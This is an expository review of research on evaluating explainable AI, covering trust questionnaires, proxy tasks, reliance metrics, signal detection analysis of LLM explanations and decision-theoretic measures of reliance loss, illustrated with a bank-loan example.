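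The effect seems to come from expertise in the subject, not from something peculiar to doctors. In another task, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. The students then responded to the highlights much as the doctors had with the X-rays. The bank's officers know a great deal about credit, so they are the people most likely to approve the model because the false explanation mentions missed payments.

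Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weak. Across the two tasks with a lay group, only one of four comparisons was significant, and the students hardly reacted to anything in the X-ray explanations. The exclusions are also puzzling, because the study reports keeping only laypeople who had classified all four images wrongly. Someone guessing between two answers would do that one time in sixteen, yet 18 of the 22 students remained in the X-ray analysis.

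Even a clear result would have shown only that laypeople can read a score. In practice, explanations rarely come with a score, and no participant had to judge from the explanation itself whether it was faithful.

### Proxy tasks

Some researchers test whether people can use the explanation to guess what the model will do, instead of asking them about trust. This proxy task stands in for the decisions people would make with the model's help, and it is appealing because each guess is either right or wrong. But scores depend on the explanation's fidelity, so somebody who learned the bank's false rules would do well and still not know that the model refuses everyone in the north.

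Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a proxy task with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, along with explanations from a simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. An inductive explanation showed four plates the AI considered similar. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients it had recognised, with their fat content. In the proxy task, which 183 people completed, participants knew the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the actual task, other participants saw the AI's recommendation and judged the plate themselves.

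People trusted and preferred the inductive explanations in the proxy task but the deductive ones in the actual task. A designer who had run only the proxy study would have chosen the explanations that people liked less in the actual task.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to attention. A person who has to guess the AI's answer must study the explanation, but a person judging a plate of food can skim or ignore it, and people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. In a third study, the researchers asked participants to think aloud while deciding, and suspected that this also made participants try harder than usual. Similarly, an officer who studies the bank's explanation carefully in a quiet room may skim or ignore it on a busy afternoon.

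Even when participants rated their trust during the actual task, their ratings did not match their performance. They noticed the AI's errors more often with the inductive explanations but gave the deductive ones higher trust ratings. The researchers could detect this mismatch only because they knew each plate's fat content and could check participants' decisions against it.

The experiments compared two styles of explanation on one topic, so they show that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead but not how often. Proxy tasks remain useful for finding out whether people can follow an explanation when they try. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* complains more broadly that researchers now test explanations against every task-independent criterion they can think of.

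### How often researchers ask people

Most papers on explainable AI involve no test with people, though the exact share is uncertain. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on the subject from the past decade. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested some evaluation by people. They read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported a human study.

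The figure depends on the search terms. A paper was among the 253 only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The phrase "user study" and the word "participants" do not qualify. Buçinca and colleagues' title and abstract describe two online experiments and an in-person study but contain no qualifying phrase, so the search would have counted their paper among those that did not consult people.

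Another survey suggests that the search missed many such papers. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, used broader search terms, including "user study" and "participant", and found 97 papers with human evaluations at just nine conferences over five years. All of Scopus is unlikely to contain only 31 more over a decade. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a survey that found evaluations with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences.

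Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They could have estimated the error by reading a random sample of the 18,001 papers their second search excluded. If 10 papers in a sample of 200 had contained a human study, the true total would be roughly 1,000, or between 5% and 6%. Their figure is therefore best read as a lower bound, but even a large correction would not change the conclusion that most papers include no human study.

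Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations that amounted to asking participants whether they found a method explainable, yes or no. In Rong and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 97 papers measured trust, and explanations had mixed effects on it.

### Simulated participants

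Human studies are slow and expensive, and Rong and colleagues suggest using models to simulate human evaluation at lower cost. A language model can fill in a trust questionnaire in seconds, and a researcher could ask it to answer as a loan officer or a doctor. It is an open question whether such answers can replace people's answers in trust studies. Plausible answers would not be enough evidence, because a model trained on human writing could reproduce the correlation between ratings of "reliable" and "dependable" without responding to an explanation as people do.

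A fair test would run the same experiment on simulated and human participants and check whether each change to the materials shifted both groups' answers in the same direction and by a similar amount. The experiments described above would be demanding test cases because their results would surprise a careful reader. To match the human results, simulated participants would have to trust an app more after reading an almost empty reason, and prefer one explanation when guessing the AI's answer but another when making the decision. Since the published results may be in a language model's training data, the comparison should use new experiments with unreleased human data.

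If people trust an explanation partly because they have only skimmed it, as Buçinca and colleagues' account of attention suggests, a language model that processes every word may behave more like a participant in the proxy task than like a busy loan officer. Like most human volunteers, it also has nothing to lose from a bad loan. Collecting 10,000 answers from one language model would not be equivalent to asking 10,000 independent people, because the answers would share the model's errors. Simulation could still help researchers find confusing questions before they pay anyone to answer them.

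## Scoring trust against correct answers

A model's individual answers can often be marked right or wrong, unlike a questionnaire rating of how much someone trusts the model. For example, a bank can show a loan officer the model's answers on old applications whose outcomes the bank knows, then check whether the officer accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) trace the comparison of people's trust with a system's reliability to research on automation in the 1980s and 1990s. They describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in it but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so ratings alone would have overstated the improvement.

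### Over-reliance, under-reliance and false trust

Suppose an officer decides 100 old applications alone, then sees the model's answer to each and makes a final decision. The officer's first decisions are correct for 70 of the applications, and the model's answers are correct for 80.

| Officer's first decision | Model's answer | Applications | Officer ends with the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
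| **Right** | Right | 60 | 60 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 20 | 12 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The model is wrong about 20 applications and the officer accepts 13 of those answers, so the over-reliance rate is 65%. The model is right about 80 and the officer rejects 8 of those answers, so the under-reliance rate is 10%.

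*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged correct. The officer accepts 85 answers, 13 of them wrong, so false trust is about 15%. The over-reliance rate counts the same 13 mistakes but divides them by the total number of wrong answers, not the number accepted.

Some common measures don't depend on whether answers are correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, which is 85% here. It defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer, which is 15 out of 30. An officer who tossed a coin in every disagreement would score about the same on both. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found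 that eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance.

### Relative reliance on the AI and on oneself

The officer's over-reliance rate of 65% overstates how often the model misled them, because in 10 of the 13 cases the officer had already made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that there is a major ethical difference between AI advice leading someone to abandon a right decision and the person getting it wrong anyway. They therefore ask people to decide before seeing the advice, and count only cases where the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right.

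This gives two measures:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions that the person corrects on right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions that meet right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions that the person keeps against wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions that meet wrong advice

The officer's RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6, and RSR is 7/10, or 0.7. Ideally both would be 1. Neither score means much alone, since an officer who always copied the model would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. The two scores add up to 1 for anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. This officer's add up to 1.3, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

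The two measures use only 30 of the 100 applications. RSR uses ten of those, so one different decision would change it by 0.1. Asking for a first decision may also change what people do next. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. An officer who decides first in a study may therefore be harder to sway than one who sees the model's answer straight away at work.

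*Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem when people's first decisions were not recorded, by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. Suppose 40% of the control group judge an application correctly, compared with 70% of the people who saw a correct answer from the model. The advice raised accuracy by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. This method estimates the average but cannot identify which people changed their minds.

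### Competing meanings of "appropriate"

Raees and Papangelis find three views of appropriate reliance in the literature. The traditional view compares the advice with the final decision, and the appropriateness view is the one Schemmer and colleagues propose. The dominance view asks whether the technology influenced the person for better or for worse. Of the 22 experiments, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The three views label the same behaviour as follows:

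| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| **Wrong** | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| **Right** | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
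| **Right** | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| **Right** | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In two further combinations, a person abandons a decision that the advice has just confirmed. This is rare; Spillner and colleagues saw it in 0.68% of cases.

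The three views conflict most in the first row. If an officer corrects a mistake by following the model's good advice, this is appropriate reliance under two of the views and over-reliance under the third. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance even if their participants behaved identically.

Schemmer and colleagues cite an older definition from automation researchers, under which reliance is appropriate whenever it produces the best joint performance. By this definition, a person who is right 50% of the time should always follow a system that is right 99% of the time. Raees and Papangelis object that somebody who does this is merely complying.

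The bank's officer makes 79 correct decisions, but copying the model every time would have produced 80. By the older definition, the officer should have done that. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the right approach depends on the kind of errors the model makes. If its errors are random and nobody can spot them, people should always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the model. If its errors have a pattern, somebody who recognises the pattern can do better than either. An officer who chose correctly in all 30 disagreements would make 90 correct decisions.

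### Explanations of a language model's answers

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, right or wrong. Some also generate a reasoning trace, a long text that works towards the answer before giving it. Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations and traces help people recognise wrong answers that they cannot check themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems.

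The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups. Everyone saw the problems and the answers of a model called DeepSeek R1, and one group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by another model
- a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons for and against the answer.

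A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everybody, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so they had some reason to think about the answers.

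The results were as follows, in percent:

| | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 57.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 53.1 |
| **Summary** | 58.5 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 56.4 | 57.5 |
| **One-sided** | 66.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| **Reasoning trace** | 64.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
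| **Two-sided** | 57.3 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 59.1 | 60.4 |

Accuracy is the share of correct judgements. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it equals 100% minus false trust. Palod and colleagues also report a second set of figures, which differs from the first by up to 1.4 points. For example, it lists a recall of 76.0% and an accuracy of 60.4% for reasoning traces. Those percentages fit groups of 23 or 24 people, so the second set probably leaves out a few participants.

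Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They write that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The table supports only some of the paper's conclusions. The paper reports that explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which a footnote attributes to the participants' limited knowledge. Compared with the answer alone, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. Summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the paper reports this improvement only for two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations best fit the charge of indiscriminate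 persuasion, since they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory can be used to test the claim about discrimination. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which applies the theory to recommender systems, describes it as separating two things: people's ability to tell signal from noise and their tendency to say yes. When the theory is applied to trust in a model's answers, a right answer is the signal. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm.

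In signal detection theory, each answer gives a person an impression of how sound it is. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The person accepts every answer that seems sounder than some threshold. Lowering the threshold leads them to accept more right answers (hits) and more wrong ones (false alarms), without making them any better at telling the two apart.

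If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the person's judgements:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between a person's average impressions of right and wrong answers. It is 0 for somebody who cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, measures where the person sets the threshold for accepting an answer, and a negative value means they accept answers readily.

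For reasoning traces, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.54) is 0.10, so d′ is 0.57 and c is −0.39. The same calculation for every group gives:

| | Sensitivity, d′ | Response bias, c |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| **Summary** | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| **One-sided** | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| **Two-sided** | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| **Reasoning trace** | 0.57 | −0.39 |

People who saw reasoning traces therefore told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. The reasoning-trace group accepted more answers, both right and wrong, because their threshold for accepting an answer was lower. With two-sided explanations, the threshold was about the same as with no explanation, which is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But the paper's claim that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones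 does not fit its figures.

These estimates are imprecise. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% interval for each d′ is about ±0.36, so the gap of 0.38 between two-sided explanations and the answer alone could be due to chance.

The paper's appendix reports a regression that adjusts for differences between participants and between problems. Compared with two-sided explanations, the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone (p = 0.032) and 1% higher with reasoning traces (p = 0.93). Without these adjustments, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (95% interval −2.6 to 17.0). The appendix does not compare reasoning traces with the answer alone, but accuracy was 7.4 points higher with traces. The study therefore provides about as much evidence that traces help as that two-sided explanations do.

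One other difference in people's judgements was significant in the regression. When the answer was wrong, the odds of accepting it were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). The ratio for reasoning traces was 1.40 (p = 0.14), so it is unclear whether traces lead people to accept more wrong answers than two-sided explanations do. The appendix reports tests of twelve such differences, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

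Calculating d′ for each participant would be better, because pooling people with different thresholds tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is. But each person judged only four right and four wrong answers. Someone who accepted all four right answers would have a hit rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few cases, the correction would strongly affect the result.

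### Familiarity and perceived helpfulness

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. Palod and colleagues write that two-sided explanations help most when people doubt their ability to solve the problem. This holds for participants who thought they might solve it given time. They judged 64.0% of cases correctly with two-sided explanations, 61.7% with traces and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who could not solve the problem, traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations, with higher accuracy (58.9% against 56.7%) and less false trust (43.9% against 45.9%). These are subgroups of a small study, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

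Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of cases for one-sided explanations and 56.5% for reasoning traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from only the problem and R1's final answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer. Participants evidently rated how well they could follow the argument.

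Participants who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. Those who did not find it helpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues infer that the more an explanation convinces people, the worse they become at detecting errors. But participants judged the answer before rating the explanation, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that its answer was wrong.

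### How false trust depends on the model's accuracy

False trust depends on the model as well as the user. If the model is right with probability p, and the user accepts right answers at rate H and wrong ones at rate F, then

false trust = F(1 − p) ÷ [F(1 − p) + Hp].

People who behave like those who saw reasoning traces would accept 75% of right answers (H = 0.75) and 54% of wrong ones (F = 0.54). Given 1,000 answers from a model that is right half the time, they would accept 375 right answers and 270 wrong ones, and false trust would be 41.9%. If the model were right 90% of the time, they would accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones, and false trust would fall to 7.4%, even though they would be no better at spotting errors.

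A false trust rate should therefore be compared with the model's error rate, which is the false trust rate of somebody who accepts every answer. If the bank replaced a model that was right half the time with one that was right 90% of the time, this baseline would fall from 50% to 10%. Officers' false trust could then fall sharply even if the new explanations made them worse at catching errors.

Palod and colleagues chose an accuracy of 50% partly because false trust is rare when a model is nearly perfect. Their figures are weak evidence of how often people would accept wrong answers from a more reliable model. The calculation above assumes that H and F stay the same, but Yin and colleagues found that trust depends on observed accuracy, so people might accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, after seeing the model do well.

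The measure also fails for very cautious users. Palod and colleagues write that somebody who judged every answer wrong would have the lowest false trust, but their formula would give zero divided by zero. Somebody who accepted one right answer and rejected every other answer would score a perfect 0%.

### What language models know and what users think they know

In Palod and colleagues' study, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones even with the best explanations. One possible reason is that the text leaves out information the model has. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give some indication of whether its answer is right, but users usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this possibility by comparing users' confidence in an answer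 with the model's own.

The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

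Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between users and models. One, the calibration gap, concerns whether confidence matches accuracy on average. If somebody is 90% sure of each of 30 answers and 15 are right, their confidence is 40 points too high. To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence, measured the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Users had a much higher calibration error than the models. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated the models' accuracy.

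The discrimination gap concerns whether people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The researchers measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. If a model is right 55% of the time, someone who gives every answer a confidence of 55% is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

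| | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| **PaLM2** | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the users' AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32, and the AUC of 0.75 for the models' probabilities corresponds to about 0.95. The probabilities contained a good deal of information about correctness that users did not get from the explanations. Subject knowledge did not seem to help users. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the evidence for any difference was weak.

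In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the ratings for explanations whose tone matched the model's own confidence, which simulated a system that sounds unsure when its confidence is low.

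However, participants' own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Someone who correctly doubts one of four options still has to find the right one among the other three. A loan officer has only two options, so rejecting a wrong refusal means making the right decision.

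All three models are several generations old as of October 2026, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The study still shows that people can fail to recognise a wrong answer because of what the text leaves out, as well as because of poor judgement.

### Why good decisions do not settle whether to deploy a model

A good score does not show that people used the explanation. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw suggestions from an AI that was 73% accurate. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction.

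The AI had agreed with the participant's first choice in each of those cases, so the participant had little reason to read on. But participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases, and those who decided quickly were at least as accurate as those who took longer.

All these measures also apply to single answers, but the decision to deploy a model depends on more than single answers. A participant who judged all eight of R1's answers correctly in Palod and colleagues' study would not have learned how often R1 is right, because the researchers had arranged for half the answers to be wrong. Participants also rated their trust in the system as a whole, but the study had no correct answer to score that rating against.

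In the bank example, the correct answers show only who repaid. When the model refuses a northerner who would have defaulted, the officer gains a point for accepting the refusal, even if the model's only reason was the applicant's address. An officer who also overrules the model when it refuses northerners with modest debts and clean records could score very well without noticing the model's rule about the north.

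## Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting a wrong answer, but this definition can count good judgement as over-reliance. Suppose an officer knows that when they disagree with the model about a certain kind of applicant, the model is right 90% of the time. Following the model is then the best choice, but it will count as over-reliance in the 10% of cases where the model is wrong.

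Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition also leads to contradictions. The officer who reviewed 100 old applications made 70 correct decisions alone and 79 with the model, which was itself correct on 80. By these totals, the officer under-relied on the model, since copying it every time would have given one more correct decision. But the officer also accepted 13 wrong answers and rejected only 8 right ones, which is over-reliance when judged by individual mistakes.

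According to Guo and colleagues, the usual definition mixes up two problems. A person may misjudge how often the model is right, or may know this but fail to recognise the cases in which it is wrong. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, though choosing the answer less likely to be right is a smaller fault when the two answers were about equally likely than when one was much more likely.

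### A baseline and two benchmarks

Guo and colleagues treat the officer's task as a choice between two recommendations, the officer's own first judgement and the model's answer. The reliance level γ is the probability that the officer follows the model when the two differ:

γ = Pr(final decision = model's answer | model's answer ≠ first judgement)

This is the same as the switch fraction. It leaves out cases where the two agree, because those cases don't show which one the officer followed.

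To judge whether a reliance level is too high, Guo and colleagues compare the officer with an imaginary rational user. This user knows how often the model and the officer are each right about every kind of case, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Four quantities enter the comparison:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Rational baseline, R∅** | The payoff from always following the model or always following the person, whichever is better |
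| **Rational benchmark, R** | The payoff of the rational user, who chooses case by case |
| **Restricted benchmark, Rᵐ** | The payoff of a rational user who must follow the model exactly as often as the real person did |
| **Observed performance, B** | The payoff the real person achieved |

The difference R − R∅ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two recommendations. The person's shortfall, R − B, splits into two parts, which Guo and colleagues express as shares of that attainable gain:

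reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R∅)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R∅)

Reliance loss is the drop in decision quality from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose another officer reviews 100 applications with a weaker model. They agree on 60, and both are right about 47 of those. They disagree on the other 40:

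| Applicants | Disagreements | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salaried** | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| **Self-employed** | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Always following the model would give 47 + 18 + 5 = 70 correct decisions, and always following the officer would give 64, so the baseline is 0.70. The rational user follows the model on salaried applicants and the officer on self-employed ones, which gives 47 + 18 + 15 = 80 correct decisions. The benchmark is therefore 0.80, with a reliance level of 50%.

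The officer follows the model in 26 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 65%. A rational user who had to follow it 26 times would do so for all 20 salaried applicants and 6 self-employed ones. For each of those six, the chance of a correct decision falls from three quarters to one quarter, so the expected number of correct decisions falls by three. The restricted benchmark is therefore 0.77.

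Of the 26 answers the officer accepts, 15 are right and 11 are wrong. The officer keeps the first judgement in the other 14 cases and is right in 6 of them. The officer therefore makes 47 + 15 + 6 = 68 correct decisions, an observed performance of 0.68. The attainable gain is 0.10, so reliance loss is 0.03/0.10 = 30% and discrimination loss is 0.09/0.10 = 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because the officer does worse than the baseline.

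### What each loss suggests doing

If reliance loss is high, the person probably misjudges the model's overall accuracy, and Guo and colleagues suggest showing them its accuracy on held-out data. If discrimination loss is high, the person needs help telling which answers to accept. For example, the bank could tell the officer that when the officer and the model disagree about a self-employed applicant, the model is usually wrong. Guo and colleagues also mention better incentives and designs that make people think before accepting an answer.

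The two remedies are hard to apply separately. The officer in the example accepted about 65% of the model's answers whether they were right or wrong, and so could barely tell them apart. If the officer's only change were to follow the model half the time, the expected number of correct decisions would fall from 68 to 67. Someone who cannot tell the cases apart does best by always following this model, because it is right in 23 of the 40 disagreements. The 50% reliance level is ideal only for a user with perfect discrimination. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

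### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three published experiments. They plotted the payoffs without printing exact values, and based their conclusions on the order of the payoffs and the rough differences between them.

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their performance and their acceptance of the AI's answers both rose as they received more information from it. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone did better than people with any form of assistance, and that even a rational user would have gained little from combining people's judgements with the AI's. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing that people and AI do better together.

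Reliance loss was similar whether people saw heatmaps, which highlight the words that influenced the AI's answer, or a statement of the AI's accuracy. But discrimination loss was lower with the statement. This is surprising, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it can't by itself show which answers are wrong. The figure may help people compare the AI's accuracy with their own confidence about each review.

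A 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational user would, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would not have helped much.

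In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction with the question, and another made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first apparently brought people closer to the right rate of following the AI but did not help them choose when to follow it.

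Guo and colleagues also conclude that people did better when they gave a probability of re-arrest than when they answered yes or no. Part of this difference comes from the scoring rule, 1 − (a − θ)², where a is the answer and θ is 1 if the defendant was arrested again and 0 otherwise. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75, while someone who picks yes or no by coin toss averages 0.50. Comparisons within each task avoid this problem. People with the AI beat unaided people when giving probabilities but did about the same when answering yes or no.

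People working with AI have struggled to reach even the baseline in other experiments too. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that, on average, such teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

### Why explanations add nothing for a perfect user

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that a perfectly rational user gains nothing from many common explanations. Let s be the unknown fact, such as whether an applicant will default, x the applicant's features, and ŷ the model's answer. The explanation z is computed from x and ŷ, so once the user has seen those two, z can't change the probability of default:

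p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The user therefore makes the same choice with or without the explanation and gets the same expected payoff. Information theorists call z a garbling of x and ŷ, meaning that it can lose information about s but not add any. If x includes everything the model uses, the model's answer adds no information about s either. A perfect user who knows that 20% of applicants with these features default learns nothing more from the model's answer, "lend", or from the explanation for it.

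The theorem assumes a user who already knows how features relate to outcomes. It also assumes that x and ŷ determine the explanation, which is true if the model is fixed and the question concerns one case. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model doesn't know which model they have. Two models might refuse the same applicant, one because of debts and the other because of postcode. Even a perfect user would then learn something from a faithful explanation that they couldn't learn from the features and the refusal. So the theorem applies to accepting an answer, but it doesn't extend to approving a model without further assumptions.

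One of Guo, Ustun and Hullman's own demonstrations is about the model as a whole. They trained two models, one with toxic comments in its data and one without, and asked which was which. The explanations listed features found in the model's internal activity. An explanation listing three features was enough on its own to give a rational user nearly all the attainable gain. The researchers used a language model to simulate the human user, and its accuracy rose by four percentage points when the explanations listed five features. The simulated user therefore missed much of the information in the explanations, though a person might have responded differently.

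### What explanations can do for real users

Real users don't know every pattern in the data, and they can overlook information they already have. An explanation may help a loan officer notice an applicant's missed payments, even though these were already on the form. The officer can also compare how the model uses a feature with their own understanding of what makes a borrower risky. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* adds that some explanations do provide new information about the answer, such as a probability that the prediction is correct.

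Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring three things before concluding that an explanation has failed. The first is how much a rational user would gain from the features, compared with making the same decision in every case. The second is how much of that gain people already achieve in their own decisions. The third is how much performance actually changes when researchers give people the explanation. Without the first two, researchers can't tell whether a disappointing result means that the explanation was bad or that the task left nothing to improve.

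They applied this method to Lai and Tan's data and to a task from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which people classified product reviews as positive or negative. In Lai and Tan's deception task, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the attainable gain. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). For product reviews, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Accuracy rose by at most one point for book reviews and fell by up to two for beer reviews.

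However, heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy in the deception task, by 7 points (3 to 10), even though random highlighting can't help anyone understand a review. Lai and Tan found that people who saw these heatmaps accepted more of the AI's answers. Since the AI was better than people at this task, accepting more of its answers would raise accuracy even if people understood nothing more. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that people understood an explanation.

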